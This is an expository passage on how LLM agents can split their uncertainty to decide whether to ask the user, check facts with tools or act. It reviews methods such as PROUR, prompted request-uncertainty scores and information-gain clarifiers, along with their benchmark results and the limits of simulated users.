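Suppose a traveler asks for a hotel in Lyon without saying whether she wants to be near the station or near the conference. The agent would book a different hotel under each interpretation. If the two interpretations are equally likely, it has 1 bit of uncertainty about what to book, all of it from disagreement between the interpretations. The traveler can remove that uncertainty by answering one question. If she had asked for the hotel nearest the station and the agent didn't know which of two hotels that was, every interpretation of her request would leave it evenly split between the two. The disagreement between interpretations would then be zero, and the agent could resolve its uncertainty by checking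 a map.

In the earlier notation, this disagreement is the mutual information I(Y; Z | x), where x is the request, Y the right action and Z the user's goal. The user can resolve this part of the agent's uncertainty if she knows her goal. As the lottery example showed, the agent's predictions alone cannot show whether anybody knows Z, so clarification ensembling assumes that people know what they want. This assumption is usually reasonable for intentions, but it doesn't extend to facts about the world.

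The standard split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also has a practical problem with language models. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey built around 120 papers, point out that a company usually deploys one model. The formula measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between models, so with only one model it gives zero and counts even plain ignorance as aleatoric. Several interpretations of a request are much easier to obtain than several large models.

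### Irreducible until the agent asks

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that neither label suits an agent in a conversation. Uncertainty that the agent cannot reduce from the text so far becomes reducible once it can ask a question or search documents.

The label can also change from epistemic to aleatoric. An agent may assume it is missing a fact and search for it. If the search turns up nothing that helps, the uncertainty starts to look aleatoric.

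Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay more attention to what a request leaves out. The agent may not know what task the user has in mind, or it may know the task but lack a detail, as in "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", where the answer depends on the country. They cite a 2020 study by Min and colleagues, which found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries.

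More training can't remove these gaps, because they arise when the user writes the request. Training a model on every release date still wouldn't show which country the user had in mind. Users can also leave almost anything out of a request, whereas a table of sales records has a limited number of columns that could be missing.

One objection is that agents could learn what to ask by imitating recorded conversations. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that this would mostly work for customer-service staff filling in a standard form, who ask much the same questions every time. But an agent that copied the pattern might ask for something the customer had already said, and the staff in the recordings may not have asked the best questions.

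### Clarify, verify or act

Li and colleagues turn the comparison of interpretations into a rule for choosing whom or what to consult. Their system, PROUR, repeats the following steps throughout a conversation:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes one plausible interpretation of the user's goal. It does this five times, without seeing its earlier attempts.
2. For each interpretation, the model proposes four possible next actions, such as a particular database search or a reply to the user. PROUR pools the proposals and drops invalid ones and duplicates.
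3. The model gives each action in the pool a probability under each interpretation.
4. PROUR calculates how much the interpretations disagree about the next action and how much entropy remains within each one.
5. If the disagreement is above 0.25, PROUR asks the user. If it isn't, but the remaining entropy is above 0.20, PROUR checks facts with its tools. Otherwise, the agent acts.

With K interpretations, p_k for the action probabilities under interpretation k and p̄ for their average, the two quantities are

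disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

remaining entropy = (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

PROUR checks for disagreement first because the right search may depend on the goal. For example, a customer who wants to leave later today needs a different search from one who wants to leave tomorrow.

Li and colleagues label the disagreement aleatoric and the remaining entropy epistemic, but only to show where the information is. Much of the remaining entropy is also aleatoric by the definition used so far. For example, an agent that hasn't yet looked up a reservation can't learn what it contains by training on more conversations. The rest of that entropy comes from the model's weaknesses, such as errors in arithmetic or a poor grasp of the airline's rules.

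PROUR compares actions, so an ambiguity that doesn't affect the next step doesn't trigger a question. If the agent has to open the reservation whatever "later" means, it can do that first. The rule therefore reflects the value of asking more closely, but it still ignores the stakes, since a wrong seat counts as much as a wrong destination. Lin and colleagues add that help is worth most before the agent does something it can't undo, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket.

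Once PROUR has decided where to look, a smaller model writes the question. The question goes either to the user or, if it is about facts, to a verifier, a language model that can read the database but not change it. The verifier must support its answer with evidence or reply "insufficient evidence".

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on τ-bench, a set of tasks in which simulated customers ask a shop or an airline for help. The agent must follow the company's policies and use its database. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed successfully, averaged over three runs of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The overall average weights the two domains equally.

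| Method | Retail | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.80 | 18.00 | 17.40 | 28.90 |
| Only asks the user | 24.30 | 26.00 | 25.15 | 23.20 |
| Only checks facts | 15.70 | 30.00 | 22.85 | 30.70 |
| A model told to choose in a prompt | 23.50 | 28.00 | 25.75 | 23.39 |
| PROUR | 27.00 | 29.33 | 28.17 | 21.33 |

PROUR scores nearly 11 percentage points higher than the agent alone, about 3 points higher than a version that only asks the user, and about 2.4 points higher than a model that simply picks a mode. With 165 tasks, each average has a standard error of up to about four points. Running every method on the same tasks makes the differences somewhat more precise, but chance could still explain the smaller ones. The results are therefore better evidence that seeking information helps than that PROUR chooses the best source.

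In a separate test, Li and colleagues examined the choice of source directly. They labeled 240 decisions from airline conversations with the mode each called for, then scored the choices by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Averaged over the three modes, PROUR scored 0.74 and the model that picked a mode from a prompt scored 0.54.

The main experiment used small models. The agent, the simulated customer, the verifier and the model that interpreted requests were all copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The model that wrote PROUR's questions had 1.7 billion. PROUR also raised the success rate of a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 37.12% to 48.20%, so the benefit isn't confined to weak agents. But that comparison leaves out versions that only ask or only check, so it doesn't show how much a stronger agent gains from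 choosing between asking and checking.

PROUR also needs about 30 model calls for each decision, and its thresholds don't transfer well between models. When GLM-4-32B was both the agent and the interpreter, the success rate was 33.26% with thresholds tuned for Qwen3-8B and 37.00% with thresholds tuned for GLM-4-32B.

### How often does the user have the missing information?

Li and colleagues labeled 19,022 steps in τ-bench conversations at which uncertainty arose, to find out what information agents typically lack. GPT-5.5 proposed the labels, and the researchers checked and corrected them. The missing information concerned the user's intentions or preferences in 10.9% of cases. In the other 89.1%, it concerned the world, including the contents of the database, the company's rules and the result of a calculation, so by this count an agent that can only ask the user would be asking the wrong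 source about nine times out of ten.

The count depends on how one classifies identifiers. The largest category, with 6,438 events, consists mainly of missing details such as user IDs and reservation numbers. Li and colleagues classify these as facts about the world because an agent can look them up in a customer's profile. But the agent may first have to ask the customer who she is. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking agent that begins by requesting the user's ID so that it can search the database.

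The same choice is explicit in the instructions for labeling the cases used to set PROUR's thresholds. If the agent needs the customer's email address or order number, the label is "epistemic", even when the agent would have to ask her for it. If all 6,438 events were counted as the user's instead, her share would rise from 10.9% to 45%. The true share of questions that only she could answer is probably between those figures, and it would differ in a business that kept less of its information in a database.

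The labels don't separate what kind of information is missing from who has it. A preference nearly always has to come from the user, but a fact may be in a database, in somebody's head or nowhere.

Suppose the sales manager tells the purchasing agent, which uses PROUR, to order enough of product A for next month. Her goal is clear, so every interpretation of her request gives the same probabilities for the next action. The agent is still unsure how much to order, so the remaining entropy is high and PROUR checks the facts. The verifier searches the sales records, finds nothing about the contract and returns "insufficient evidence". The manager knows whether the client has signed, but PROUR consults her only about what she wants. The agent might still ask her, since replying to the user is one of its ordinary actions, but the routing rule doesn't direct it to.

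The survey by Lin and colleagues similarly matches sources of uncertainty with responses. In it, an agent asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, retrieves information or defers when it lacks knowledge, and checks or repeats the query when a tool is unreliable. Deferring would at least involve the manager, but it would discard the agent's own forecast.

### Asking the model whether the request is clear

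PROUR needs the model's probabilities for particular actions, which many commercial models don't provide. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a method that needs only a prompt. Each time the model chooses an action, it also reports two numbers. Action confidence is how likely the model thinks the action is to help, given its understanding of the task. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request specifies everything, 0.5 if it leaves open at least one detail that the user probably cares about, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification when request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher.

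A single confidence score can't distinguish a hard task from a vague one. When a customer says "find me a shirt", an agent may report low confidence because the shop has many similar shirts or because the customer hasn't given a size. The agent should ask the customer a question only in the second case.

Matsnev tested the method on online shopping tasks and on household tasks simulated in text. Half the requests in each set had details removed, so a shopping request might not mention a color, or a household request might say only to "put a mug somewhere". Five models, including GPT-5.1, attempted 100 tasks of each kind, and Matsnev scored how well they recognized the incomplete requests. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68, which was 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence score and 36% higher than for agents that also kept a record of their earlier scores.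 On the shopping tasks, the average was 0.46, higher than with either alternative.

Since half the requests were incomplete, an agent that always asked would have an F1 of about 0.67. Matsnev's method does about as well on the household tasks and much worse on the shopping tasks. Averaged over the five models, it correctly chose whether to ask in 68% of household tasks but only 49% of shopping tasks, which is no better than chance.

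Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 had an F1 of 0.76 and GPT-5.1 had 0.15, because GPT-5.1 asked about only one incomplete request in ten. Two scores are more useful than one, but when a model labels a request as clear, that is weak evidence that it is.

Other tests give reasons to doubt agents' stated confidence. Oh and colleagues used it to predict whether GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 would complete customer-service tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.52 and 0.69. In experiments by Lin and colleagues with four models, stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the number of steps the agent had taken.

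Having to judge the request may also distract an agent from its task. Across the benchmarks in Matsnev's study, average success fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with two. In runs that failed only with two scores, the model often reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and then only briefly about what to do. The drop is small and might be due to chance. Three of the five benchmarks also had no details deliberately removed, so asking questions could help less there.

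### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

An agent that knows it should ask still has to find a useful question. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate model, the clarifier, to do this. After each use of a tool, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks the user one question or stays silent. Its reward during training is

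R = (1/L) [log p(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log p(goal | conversation)]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the text of the user's true goal, and L is the length of that text. A question earns a positive reward if the exchange makes the true goal more probable and a negative reward if it only distracts the model, while asking nothing earns zero. Averaged over possible goals and answers, the difference in brackets approximates the mutual information between the goal and the answer. PROUR's question writer learns from the same kind of reward, but for questions about facts, the correct next action replaces the goal.

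During training, Deng and colleagues use another program to simulate the user. It gives details only when a question is specific and relevant. If it revealed the user's whole goal in reply to "Anything else?", the clarifier would learn to ask generic questions.

The trained clarifier raised average success across five agents on τ-bench from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. With a larger clarifier that lacked this training, average success fell from 23.6% to 23.0%, even though it asked more than twice as many questions. With the Qwen3-8B agent, a clarifier rewarded for questions that another language model judged to be good lowered success from 15.4% to 13.2%, while one trained with the information-gain reward raised it to 17.8%.

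Deng and colleagues also gave the same agent the user's full intentions at the start, which removed the need to ask. It still completed only 18% of the tasks, so missing intentions were not its main problem. The 18% isn't a strict upper limit, because success exceeded 21% when the researchers allowed more questions. They suggest that an agent may handle details better when it receives them one at a time.

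Set-ups that seem alike can give quite different results. Li and colleagues rebuilt this clarifier as a baseline for PROUR and ran it with a Qwen3-8B agent on the same number of retail and airline tasks. It succeeded in 22.85% of them, five percentage points more than Deng and colleagues had reported. That difference is larger than PROUR's lead over the version that only asks the user.

An informative question isn't always valuable, as the comparison of products A and D showed. The clarifier's reward gives every part of the goal's text equal weight, so a question about the color of a gift box can score higher than one about the delivery address if the color is harder to guess.

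### Users who always know what they want

All three systems interacted with simulated users whose instructions included the goal. In Matsnev's tests, the agent only had to request clarification, without wording a question, and the benchmark then revealed the original request in full. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, following a written description of what the customer wants. If the agent asks for something the description leaves out, the simulated customer replies that she doesn't remember.

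These tests contain many cases like product A, where the manager knows the answer, but few like product B, where nobody does. An agent that assumes the user can always explain an ambiguous request will therefore rarely be wrong in them.

Real users are less dependable because they may be undecided or, as Kirchhof and colleagues warn, may not know the missing detail themselves. For example, a customer may order "the charger that fits my laptop" without knowing which model she owns. The agent might interpret her order as referring to any of several models that need different chargers. Under PROUR, it would then ask which model she has, and she could not answer.

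In the tests by Li and colleagues, asking the user raised success by 7.75 points and checking facts raised it by 5.45. If the benefit of asking shrank in proportion to the share of questions that real users could answer, asking would help less than checking when that share fell below about 70%. This rough estimate assumes that an unanswered question does no harm, although it would take up the user's time.

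A wrong answer could do more damage than no answer. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give noisy or incomplete replies. Oh and colleagues allow for this in their formula for an agent's total uncertainty over a conversation:

U(total) = U(start) + Σ [U(action) + U(observation)]

An observation is whatever a tool or the user sends back. An agent that accepts every reply as certain assumes that the user adds no uncertainty. Oh and colleagues regard estimating that uncertainty as an open problem, because the agent has to judge someone else's words. Unlike the purchasing agent, a chat agent that talks to a customer only once has no record of how often her answers prove right.

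Another reason for caution is a 2024 study by Zhang and others, cited by Kirchhof and colleagues, in which people rated only 53% of the models' follow-up questions as helpful for resolving an ambiguity. The best model in that study, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, is long out of date, so current models may do much better. The raters also judged the questions without having to answer them about their own plans.

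Simulated users don't lose patience either. τ-bench counts an extra question as one more step, while a real customer might give up after the third question. Researchers could make simulated users more realistic by giving some of them incomplete or mistaken knowledge and having others leave if the agent asks too many questions. An agent would then have to learn when a user can't help.
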